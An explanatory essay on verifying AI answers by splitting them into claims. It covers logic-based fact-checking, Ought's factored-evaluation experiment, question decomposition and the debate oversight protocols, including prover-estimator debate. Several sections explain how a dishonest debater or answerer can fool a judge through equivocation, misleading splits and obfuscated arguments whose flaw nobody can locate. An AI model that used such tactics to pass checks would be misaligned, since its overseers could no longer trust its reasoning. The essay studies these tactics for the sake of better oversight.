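Some fact-checking systems translate sentences into formal logic and test whether a claim is logically sound, meaning that it follows validly from true premises. This guards against many errors of reasoning, but the translation can lose the order of events. In ordinary propositional logic, "*A* and *B*" is equivalent to "*B* and *A*", so both stories about Amy become the same formula unless the translation also records when each event happened. To record that, the translator would have to recognise that the text conveys a sequence, even if no word states it.

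Chan and colleagues argue from such differences between logic and ordinary understanding that soundness is an unreliable test for misleading claims. Their main examples start from a single true premise, "Tariffs for France will go up 10%." Each claim in the table follows from it by a valid rule:

| Claim that follows logically | What readers will infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%. | Tariffs for other countries may go up. |
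| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates do decrease, tariffs will not go up 10%. |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | It is possible that they will not. |

The premise supports none of the inferences on the right. The first claim is sound because "*A* or *B*" is true whenever *A* is true. But people who hear "*A* or *B*" usually assume that both are possible.

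Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists the inferences readers would probably draw from a claim, a logical system checks each one, and the claim's score depends on the share that hold. For the misleading story about Amy, the list might include "Mike hit Amy because she went out with John". The implied causal link would then be an explicit claim that a checker can reject.

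They haven't tested the idea, and one of their examples shows a problem with it. They object that a system that accepts a claim only if it is sound and also meets a second criterion would reject reasonable inferences. If a source reports that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by 0.5%, people can reasonably infer that it may not, although this doesn't follow logically. Claim expansion could have the same problem. An answer that repeated the source's statement exactly might lose marks because the logical system couldn't derive "it may not".

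Chan and colleagues also argue that many users would be unable to read the logical derivation and decide for themselves, especially at scale. If users passed the task to a language model, the verdict would again depend on whether the model can predict what people will infer.

In their survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues accept the objection as a real limit on these methods. They distinguish soundness, which concerns what a claim means, from misleadingness, which concerns what people take from it. They add that splitting a text may preserve the truth of its claims but not its implicatures. But they don't see the objection as a reason to abandon logic, and they think it is weaker for claims about arithmetic.

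VeriFin is a system that compares financial claims with the figures in company filings and uses a solver to check the calculations. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. This is good evidence that a solver can keep out wrong figures, although a system that rejected every claim would also have accepted none.

The two positions are compatible. A solver can settle whether a figure is correct, but someone still has to ask what readers will conclude from it. Kekatos and colleagues also warn that a solver's guarantee applies only to the formula it receives, so if a model mistranslates the sentence, the result is a "confidently wrong certificate". Even a correct calculation can imply something false. If a company's profit falls from $100 million to $20 million and then recovers to $30 million, "profit rose by 50%" is true of the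 recovery. A solver would confirm it, but readers who don't know about the earlier fall would think the company was thriving.

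## Can a checker judge whether the parts support the whole?

In the migraine example, someone could also ask the checker whether it follows that a man of 70 can take the drug for years, if the trial result, its length and its age limit are all true. The checker would then judge the inference as well as the facts. Ought, a research organisation, tested whether people can answer such questions when they see very little of an argument, and published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The long-term aim was for people with no knowledge of a subject to spot-check experts' arguments about it.

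### One step per judge

The arguments were about Roger Ebert film reviews. Ought built a "claim tree" for each review:

1. An expert, which here means someone who had read the whole review, wrote a root claim about it. The claim had to be at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert supported the root claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. False root claims got the same support as true ones.
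3. A second expert added rebuttals, which were quotes chosen to undermine a step.

The judges had not read the review, and each judgement covered a single step. Some judges saw the root claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotes. In a debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

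Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. The trees contained 207 steps, about four per tree, and at least four judges assessed each step. For comparison, other judges saw the root claim alone, or the root claim with quotes but no subclaims.

### The weakest-link rule

Ought accepted a root claim only if every step in its tree passed. To get one figure per step from several judgements, it took a percentile of them. A low percentile lets a few sceptical judges fail a step that most judges would pass. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the figure for step *i* and *t* is the pass mark, then

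$$\text{accept the root claim} \iff \min_i s_i > t$$

The tree below is invented. It has two subclaims and therefore three steps, with four judges for each.

| Step | Judgements | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes support subclaim 1 | 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Quotes support subclaim 2 | 60%, 80%, 80%, 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Subclaims support the root claim | 20%, 40%, 70%, 90% | 35% | 55% |

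With the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, the last step fails, so the root claim fails too. Averaging the three steps would give 62.5%, and the claim would pass, because two well-supported subclaims would make up for a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The claim score would be 100%, since it counts only the subclaims. If Ought had used the median instead of the 25th percentile, the last step would have scored 55% and the claim would have passed even under the weakest-link rule.

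The weakest-link rule can also give too high a figure. The chance that every step holds can't be higher than the chance for the weakest step, but it can be much lower. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of holding, all five will hold only about 33% of the time, but the rule still gives 80%. Multiplying the steps' chances corrects this if the steps are independent.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, compared these rules on the same sets of claims to estimate whether an AI agent had completed its task. A model broke the claim "the agent succeeded" into subclaims, found evidence for each in the record of the agent's actions, and gave each a probability. The table shows how well the combined probability matched what had happened. Calibration error is the average gap between the combined probability and the actual success rate. AUC measures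 how well the combined probability separated successes from failures.

| Rule | Office tasks: calibration error | Office tasks: AUC | Coding tasks: calibration error | Coding tasks: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 51 points | 71 | 25 points | 57 |
| Weakest link | 28 points | 72 | 20 points | 56 |
| Product | 13 points | 67 | 11 points | 55 |

Averaging made the figures far too high, as expected from the invented tree, but it still ranked successes above failures about as well as the other two rules. On this evidence, the choice of rule mostly affects how strict the checker is.

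When a strict rule combines the scores for separate claims, a single mistake can sharply lower the result. In an example from King and colleagues, an agent tried to open a support case with a status that the system didn't allow. The system rejected it, the agent corrected the status, and the task succeeded. But the evidence for the claim that the agent had followed policy included the rejection and not the correction, so that claim scored 10%. Two other claims scored 95% and 93%, and the product rule, which multiplies the scores, gave an 8% chance of success.

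### How well the judges did

Judges who saw only the root claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. Quotes and subclaims helped:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Root claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
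| Root claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

In the bottom row, only one false claim passed, which suits anyone who mainly wants to keep false claims out, but more than half of the true claims failed. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%.

Ought also chose the percentile and the pass mark after seeing the data, separately for each row. It looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. For the full trees, these were the 1st percentile and a pass mark of 23%. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgements is practically the lowest one. A tree had about 32 judgements, so a single judge who gave any step less than about 23% could cause the whole tree to be rejected.

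Other settings gave much weaker results on the same trees:

| Percentile | Pass mark | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The results were unstable because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. Their estimates still gave some indication of which root claims were false. At the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates, nine trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true root claim.

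The experiment can't show that subclaims helped. The last two rows of the first table differ by about four points of accuracy, and judges of the step from subclaims to root claim could see more text than judges who had only quotes. The claims also weren't a neutral sample, because Ought employees who knew the study's purpose wrote both the claims and the trees and were told to pick claims that suited trees of this size.

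Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, presented the work as a way to learn whether certain methods of supervising AI are viable. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, later commented on the post that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no newer ones.

### Why false claims got through

Ought's study of individual errors is more informative than the averages. It used the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, and listed nine false claims that passed (the scores in the table above imply eight). Several causes could apply to one tree:

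- In eight trees, the judges did not notice that evidence for part of a claim was missing.
- In eight, a single step was too complex.
- In three, the evidence was ambiguous or figurative.
- In three, the root claim was not clearly false after all.
- In two, the second expert had chosen poor rebuttals.

One false root claim was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad that the film's political statement had reached a global audience despite the ban. The expert supported this claim with four subclaims: the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

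All four claims can be true even if the root claim is false. Nothing in them connects the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics, and the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap, perhaps because the list mentions both politics and excitement, and readers easily connect them. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and a quote can't show that something is missing from the text.

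In another tree, the false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Read alone, these words fit teenagers, but the rest of the review makes clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. For instance, it mentions that one of them is a college graduate.

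Ought describes such cases with two probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full review. Then

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

The judge who sees only *q* makes a reasonable estimate but is still wrong. A rebuttal could be about 200 characters long, while the context that cancels the quote may be spread over a review of 5,000 characters. The judges in the China tree had everything they needed to see the gap, but here the quote had lost its context, so closer attention to the step would not have helped.

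Giving judges another verdict would help with only some of these cases. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) prompts a model to mark a subclaim as "mixed" if it is true only with missing context, but a judge that never sees that context has no reason to use the label.

Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with explanations, so that an expert could write "nothing here says the politics were the reason". It also proposed smaller steps, which would need larger trees, but it had tested neither idea.

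True claims failed for different reasons. In eight of the 12 that failed at these settings, the people who built the trees made mistakes. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. One reviewer praised a film by describing scene after scene of a decent woman meeting rudeness and hostility. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no sentence in it gives much information about the film's quality, so there was little to quote.

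### Can language models tell when premises are enough?

In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) asked models a similar question. They collected about 1,000 sets of two or three premises that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written to support a conclusion. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how sufficient the premises were, meaning how reasonable they together made it to believe the conclusion. A rating of 4 allowed only minor gaps that an ordinary reader would easily fill.

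Only 27% of the sets got a 4 or a 5. One set is meant to support the conclusion that Frank Vincent, an actor in the 2005 film *Remedy*, had appeared in several mob films by Ralph De Vito. The premises are that Vincent was in *Remedy*, that he appeared in *The Sopranos* and several mob films, and that De Vito directed several mob films. These could all be true even if the mob films Vincent appeared in were not the ones De Vito directed.

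The models of the time were poor at spotting this. On an F score that penalises wrong acceptances more than missed ones, GPT-4 scored 59 out of 100 on science questions and 53 on questions about Wikipedia. A small model trained on GPT-4's ratings scored 66 and 56, but its gain on the science questions came from being stricter. When it accepted a set, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4, but it found only 57% of the sufficient sets, compared with GPT-4's 90%. The task isn't easy for people either, since annotators agreed on 79% of the sets before discussing their differences.

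Newer models seem to write better breakdowns. King and colleagues had three models judge whether subclaims together covered the claim above them. On coding tasks, the judges' approval rates were 92% to 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol's breakdowns and 67% to 82% for those of the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B. These figures were not checked against human labels, and the judges sometimes disagreed sharply. When GPT-5.6 Sol had reworded a claim to fit the task, one judge rated the meaning unchanged 75% of the time and another only 41%.

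### False claims whose prominent part is true

*When Verification Fails*, from April 2026, tests whether models notice a false combination when the most noticeable part of a claim is true. In most benchmarks, the false claims have one obvious flaw, such as a changed number, a reversed trend or a swapped name. A checker can reject them by looking only at the most prominent part. Suppose that a claim makes the assertions *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c<sub>n</sub>*, and that *c*\* is the most prominent one. A strict checker and one that takes the shortcut follow different rules:

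$$\text{strict: accept} \iff \text{every } c_i \text{ is supported} \qquad\qquad \text{shortcut: accept} \iff c^{*} \text{ is supported}$$

If the only flaw is in *c*\*, both rules give the same verdict, so a high score doesn't show which rule a model follows. The researchers therefore wrote "compositionally infeasible" claims, in which *c*\* is supported but a less prominent assertion is false.

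The researchers started from true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini built a graph with three layers: five facts read directly from the source, three statements about how those facts relate, and three conclusions drawn from those relations. It then changed one relation or conclusion slightly, left all the facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim from the result. One researcher checked the false claims by hand and kept about 85% of them.

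One chart plots the accuracy of several image-recognition systems as the images get noisier. At noise level 3, one system scores about 0.37 and the baseline about 0.22. The false claim includes this comparison but adds that the advantage is similar across most noise levels, which the chart doesn't support.

The table gives results for five of the eight commercial models in the study, in percent:

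| Model | Trials: true claims accepted | Trials: ordinary false claims rejected | Trials: compositional ones rejected | Charts: true claims accepted | Charts: ordinary false claims rejected | Charts: compositional ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 78.4 | 84.5 | 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 91.1 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 87.8 | 63.4 |
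| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 87.3 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 52.6 | 94.8 | 83.1 |

All eight models did worse on the compositional claims than on ordinary false claims in all three areas, by 2 to 27 points. Rewriting the ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style barely changed the results, so length doesn't explain the difference. The gap remained in the largest open-weight model in the study, Qwen3-32B, which rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about trials and 73.4% of the compositional ones.

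GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly half of the true claims on charts, where they seem the most careful. If accepting true claims and rejecting compositional ones count equally, all five models score between 80% and 85% on trials and between 68% and 76% on charts. They differ much more in how readily they accept claims than in how well they tell true claims from false ones. Stronger models have come out since April.

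Some claims in the test require less combining of facts than others. For example, one trial accepts only Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim repeats the medical criteria but adds that women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A checker could reject it by finding a single line in the source. Such claims are difficult mainly because the checker must look at every part.

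### Missing facts or missing relations?

A model might accept these claims because it overlooks a fact, or because it has all the facts and doesn't put them together. To find out which, the researchers gave eight models increasing amounts of help from the graphs:

| Help given along with the source | Effect on the rejection of compositional claims |
|---|---|
| The isolated facts | No consistent gain: no change for trials, slightly better for tables, worse for charts |
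| The facts and the relations between them | Better than the facts alone in all three areas |
| The facts, the relations and the correct conclusions | Close to perfect for trials and tables; for charts, only back to the level without help |

The first row is directly relevant to claim-by-claim checking because a good splitter produces a list of isolated, correct facts. Having such a list didn't make the models better at rejecting a false combination, but they improved when someone had written down how the facts fit together.

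Part of that improvement may come from models simply comparing a false claim with the statement it was based on. GPT-5-mini made each false claim by altering one statement in the graph, and the relations given as help sometimes include the unaltered statement. In the breast cancer example, one relation says that only Japanese women with the disease are eligible, which directly contradicts the false claim, so the model only has to compare two sentences. The results also cover only false claims, so they don't show whether the extra text made models reject more true claims. Despite these limits, the relations gave models something to check that the isolated facts did not.

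### Stricter, but no better at telling true from false

Perhaps the models can combine the facts but don't try. The researchers tested this by giving Gemini-3.0-Flash four different prompts. A lenient prompt used the open-world rule, under which missing evidence alone is no reason to reject a claim, and a strict prompt used the closed-world rule. The other two told the model to list the subclaims first and then apply the lenient or the strict rule to each.

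The researchers plotted the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, which gives a ROC curve. A stricter checker accepts fewer of both and moves along the same curve. A checker that tells true from false more accurately would be on a higher one. From most lenient to strictest, the order was:

1. lenient, with splitting
2. lenient
3. no special instructions
4. strict
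5. strict, with splitting

All five were on roughly the same curve. Splitting made the lenient checker more lenient and the strict one stricter. The strictest prompt caught more compositional claims but also rejected more true ones, and it still caught fewer of them than Gemini normally caught of the ordinary kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without special instructions, was on the same curve, near Gemini's strict settings.

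Training the small model Qwen3-8B on compositional examples had a similar effect. The model became more likely to reject claims in general, but its reasoning about them did not improve.

King and colleagues found much the same in October with a different task and a newer model. They gave Qwen-3.8 27B the records of 495 agent runs. When it split the task internally and gave one overall probability, the calibration error was 38 points and the AUC was 73. When it rated each subclaim in a separate call and a formula combined the ratings, the error fell to 10 points, but the AUC was 68. The separate ratings reduced the model's overconfidence but didn't make it better at telling good runs from bad ones.

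### Answering the parts without seeing the whole

All these checkers receive an argument that someone else has finished. Another approach is to change how the answerer reaches its conclusion, so that the parts can't be bent to fit it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this at Anthropic in 2023 with a model related to Claude 1.3. Their method, factored decomposition, has three stages:

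1. The model breaks a question into subquestions.
2. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model writes that answer into it first.
3. It receives the original question again with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses a final answer.

One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model identified him as a Great Dane, gave the size of a Great Dane and gave the size of a pouch, each in a separate context. It then concluded that he could not fit.

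The researchers wanted the written reasoning to be faithful, which means that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They compared factored decomposition with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, and with a version in which the model wrote and answered the subquestions in one continuous text. The figures are averages over 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
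|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

With ordinary reasoning, a mistake in the steps rarely changed the answer, so the answer can't have depended much on the steps. A checker could then approve every step and learn little about the conclusion. When the reasoning was written as questions and answers, mistakes changed the answer more often, even within one context. But that format alone made the model worse at resisting the user's suggestion. It resisted better only when it answered the subquestions in separate contexts, because a subquestion about, for example, the size of Great Danes doesn't reveal what the user believes.

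The user's suggestion still had some influence, because the model saw it when writing the subquestions and when choosing the final answer. At that last stage, the model could ignore any answers that didn't fit the suggestion. Using separate contexts protects the answers to the subquestions, but the step that combines them is as exposed to the suggestion as before.

They also lowered accuracy by about four points. One reason, also seen in claim splitting, is that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original context, and then repeated them instead of rewriting them. Relying more on the steps also makes a mistake in one of them more likely to end up in the answer. The researchers tested only one model and could not directly observe how it reached its answers.

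Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, repeated the accuracy comparison with nine later models and 1,433 multi-step questions, which the models had to answer from memory. People checked every set of subquestions, so bad splitting could not explain the results. The table shows accuracy on three of the six question sets when the model answered directly, and how it changed when the model answered the subquestions in separate calls.

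| Model | Bamboogle | FRAMES | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7% (+29.3) | 17.4% (+11.6) | 23.0% (+3.2) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.5% (+22.8) | 26.6% (+14.0) | 24.5% (+6.7) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.4% (+1.5) | 71.7% (−6.8) | 47.5% (−2.0) |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% (+2.4) | 72.4% (−6.5) | 53.9% (−7.8) |

Separate calls greatly helped the weaker models but usually made the stronger ones slightly worse. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the stronger models work through the steps without help.

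They also found that when the direct answer and the answer built from subquestions disagree, the direct answer is more likely to be wrong, so the model can answer "I don't know" instead. Checking for disagreement caught errors better than standard measures of model uncertainty. In some tests of Gemini-2.5-Pro, when the direct answer was correct, the two answers agreed more than 50 times as often as they disagreed, although part of that ratio reflects how often they agree overall.

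A checker could likewise compare its verdict on a whole answer with the verdict it gets from the separate claims. In the migraine example, all the claims pass, yet a checker that reads the full answer might still object to the advice. That conflict would be a reason to check whether the claims support the "therefore". But if the checker makes the same unsupported inference as the answerer, both verdicts will be favourable and the comparison won't expose the problem.

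## What if the model that wrote the answer also chooses how it is split?

In Ought's experiment, the person who defended a root claim also chose its subclaims, whether the claim was true or false. A model that splits its own answer also chooses the subclaims, and it can word them so that each one passes and the gap between them is hard to see.

Researchers ran into this problem while studying debate, a method for supervising AI that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tried this with people in place of the AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Barnes, Christiano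 and colleagues report in *Writeup* that early debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

### One number, counted twice

The team's example debate narrows down to the claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The dishonest debater defends the claim with two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Their truth depends on where 5 belongs:

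| Where 5 belongs | "Three primes between 0 and 5" | "Two primes between 5 and 10" | Can the counts be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower interval only | True (2, 3, 5) | False (7) | Yes |
| Upper interval only | False (2, 3) | True (5, 7) | Yes |
| Both intervals | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | No, 5 counts twice |
| Neither interval | False (2, 3) | False (7) | No, 5 is missing |

Every reading has a flaw, but a debater can avoid all the flaws by never settling on one reading. The debater can say the primes are 2, 3 and 5 when the judge asks about the lower interval, and 5 and 7 when the judge asks about the upper one. A checker that receives the subclaims separately would probably pass both, giving a claim score of 100%.

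The general pattern is an argument that *X* is true and that *X* implies *Y*. *X* has one reading that is true but doesn't imply *Y*, and another that implies *Y* but is false. A shared name can cause the same confusion by accident, but here the answerer can pick whichever reading suits the question.

This also happened in the physics debates. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air inside it, or only the ice that remains. The remaining ice does displace more water, but the ice and air together don't, and the water spills over only if the total displacement increases. The debater used one meaning to defend the increase and the other to defend the spill. The honest debater found this hard to explain to a judge, partly because the rules limited each argument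 to 250 characters.

### Holding the answerer to one meaning

The team's remedy was cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the part of the argument under attack. The opponent can ask it the same question repeatedly, for example ten times, and show the judge one of the answers. This suits AI models because they can be copied. For human debaters, the team had to imitate it with workarounds such as going back to an earlier round.

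In the primes debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy replies that it means more than 5 and at most 10. This puts 5 in the lower interval and makes the second subclaim false, so the judge only has to decide whether there are one or two primes from 6 to 10.

If the copy had put 5 in both intervals, both subclaims would have been true, but the honest debater would have objected that they don't add up to the conclusion. The rules let debaters object to the overall structure of an argument as well as to single subclaims. If the copy had given different answers at different times, the honest debater could have shown the judge the contradiction.

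In the migraine example, a checker could ask a copy of the answerer which drug "it" refers to in "It was approved in 2024". If the reply is the new drug, the claim is false. If the reply is the earlier drug, the claim is true but doesn't support the advice about the new one.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several physics debates, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate. They expected that a debater might get around it by being evasive, so they proposed that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later.

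### True claims in a misleading frame

An answerer can mislead people without using an ambiguous word if it can choose how they consider the question. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down wrongly and then made true claims about the parts. For instance, an answerer could split "Can my father take this drug for years?" into whether the drug works and whether regulators have approved it. Both answers could be yes, but neither would cover long-term use or use by a man of 70.

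Honest debaters did better when they could present their own argument as well as attack a frame like this. The team therefore had both debaters submit arguments at the same time, each with its own subclaims, and then object to each other's arguments. A judge who sees two ways of splitting the question can notice what one leaves out.

A later version of the debate rules let debaters dispute the link between the subclaims and the main answer. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes an extra question that accompanies every argument: given all the subquestions and answers in this round, which main answer is better? Without this question, an honest debater who had to pick a subclaim to dispute would have had none to pick when all of them were true.

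### Flaws that neither side can find

These remedies help only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which subclaim is false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a large number from a cryptography challenge. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks some number *X* and makes two subclaims, that there is no prime factor below *X* and that there is none above it. At least one must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's correct proof.

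A second example shows how to build such arguments on purpose. Let *F* be a false conclusion, and let *A*, *B* and *C* be statements that are each 50% likely to be true. The arrow means "if … then".

1. To defend *F*, the debater asserts *A* and *A* → *F*.
2. To defend *A*, the debater asserts *B* → *A* and (*B* → *A*) → *A*.
3. To defend *A* → *F*, the debater asserts *C* → (*A* → *F*) and (*C* → (*A* → *F*)) → (*A* → *F*).

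Exactly one of the four statements in steps 2 and 3 is false, and each has a 25% chance of being that one:

| Case | The false statement |
|---|---|
| *A* and *B* are false | (*B* → *A*) → *A* |
| *A* is false, *B* is true | *B* → *A* |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | (*C* → (*A* → *F*)) → (*A* → *F*) |
| *A* and *C* are true | *C* → (*A* → *F*) |

Each further round doubles the number of statements and still leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, so the claim score is 99.9% even though the conclusion is false. All the inferences are valid, so checking the links would not help. A checker could apply the weakest-link rule to all 1,024 statements, but if it wrongly rejected 1% of true statements, it would also reject almost every correct argument of that length.

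Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof. But they found they could construct less suspicious arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. One had around 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single part to favour the honest side. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or would take many flaws to overturn.

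### How prover–estimator debate responds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, June 2025) proposes a protocol in which the answerer, called the prover, still chooses the split. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, not find the flaw.

1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
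3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the steps repeat.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

The prover earns points by showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the estimator gave the current claim, and let *a* be 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. A random draw from the estimator's new probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and *m* is 1 if the current claim comes out true as a result and 0 if not. In the last round, *m* is the person's verdict. The prover's reward for the round is then

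$$R = w \cdot a \cdot (m - p)$$

where the weight *w* grows from round to round. The estimator receives −*R*. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees with its answer.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. The prover then picks a subclaim for the person to judge and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1 points (before weighting), but once in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover gets no advantage from hiding the flaw.

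Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a dishonest debater could use this kind of argument to force a draw in older versions of debate, because a debater who couldn't find the flaw in an opponent's argument lost.

### What the protocol assumes

The mathematical guarantee requires that an honest prover know the answer to every subclaim it uses and that its argument be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't easily change the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being judged wrongly, the chance of a wrong conclusion must be at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

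Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The majority would disappear only if a quarter of those favourable studies were wrong, so ρ = 4. But if a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, a 10% chance of error in each can make it fail every time, so ρ = 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, the drug example needs roughly 64 debates and the ten-part argument roughly 1,000, which is about as many as when an opponent picks subclaims at random.

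If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a correct argument. Buhl and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful rather than less safe, but much less useful if it affects many questions. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from her original post, and that arguments that need every step to be correct don't qualify as stable.

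The estimator must also be about as capable as the prover. In the same discussion, Irving said that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against. Even when the two models are equally capable, the bound on the estimator's extra computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The way the paper's first version defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires the correct answers, so the construction can't serve as a training method.

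### Who judges the step to the conclusion?

In the June 2025 announcement, this is the judge's job. In each round, the judge decides whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with its earlier probability for the claim they support. If the subclaims are irrelevant, a careful judge shouldn't let them change the claim's probability much.

In the mathematical version, a fixed function performs this step, so nobody has to judge it. The function is known to everyone in advance and uses the answers to the subclaims to calculate whether the claim is true. It might require all the subclaims to be true, for instance, or a majority. The theorem assumes this function is correct.

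For an argument in ordinary language, a person or a model would have to replace the function and notice that the two intervals of primes overlap, or that trial results for younger adults don't show what is safe at 70. Ought's judges often missed gaps like these. Prover–estimator debate reduces the number of subclaims someone has to check, but it still needs a reliable judge of how they fit together.

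The first test with trained models suggests this can't be taken for granted. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. Two commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with the smallest model, and the prover hardly changed during training. Subclaims also drifted from the claims they were meant to support. In one sample debate, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first.

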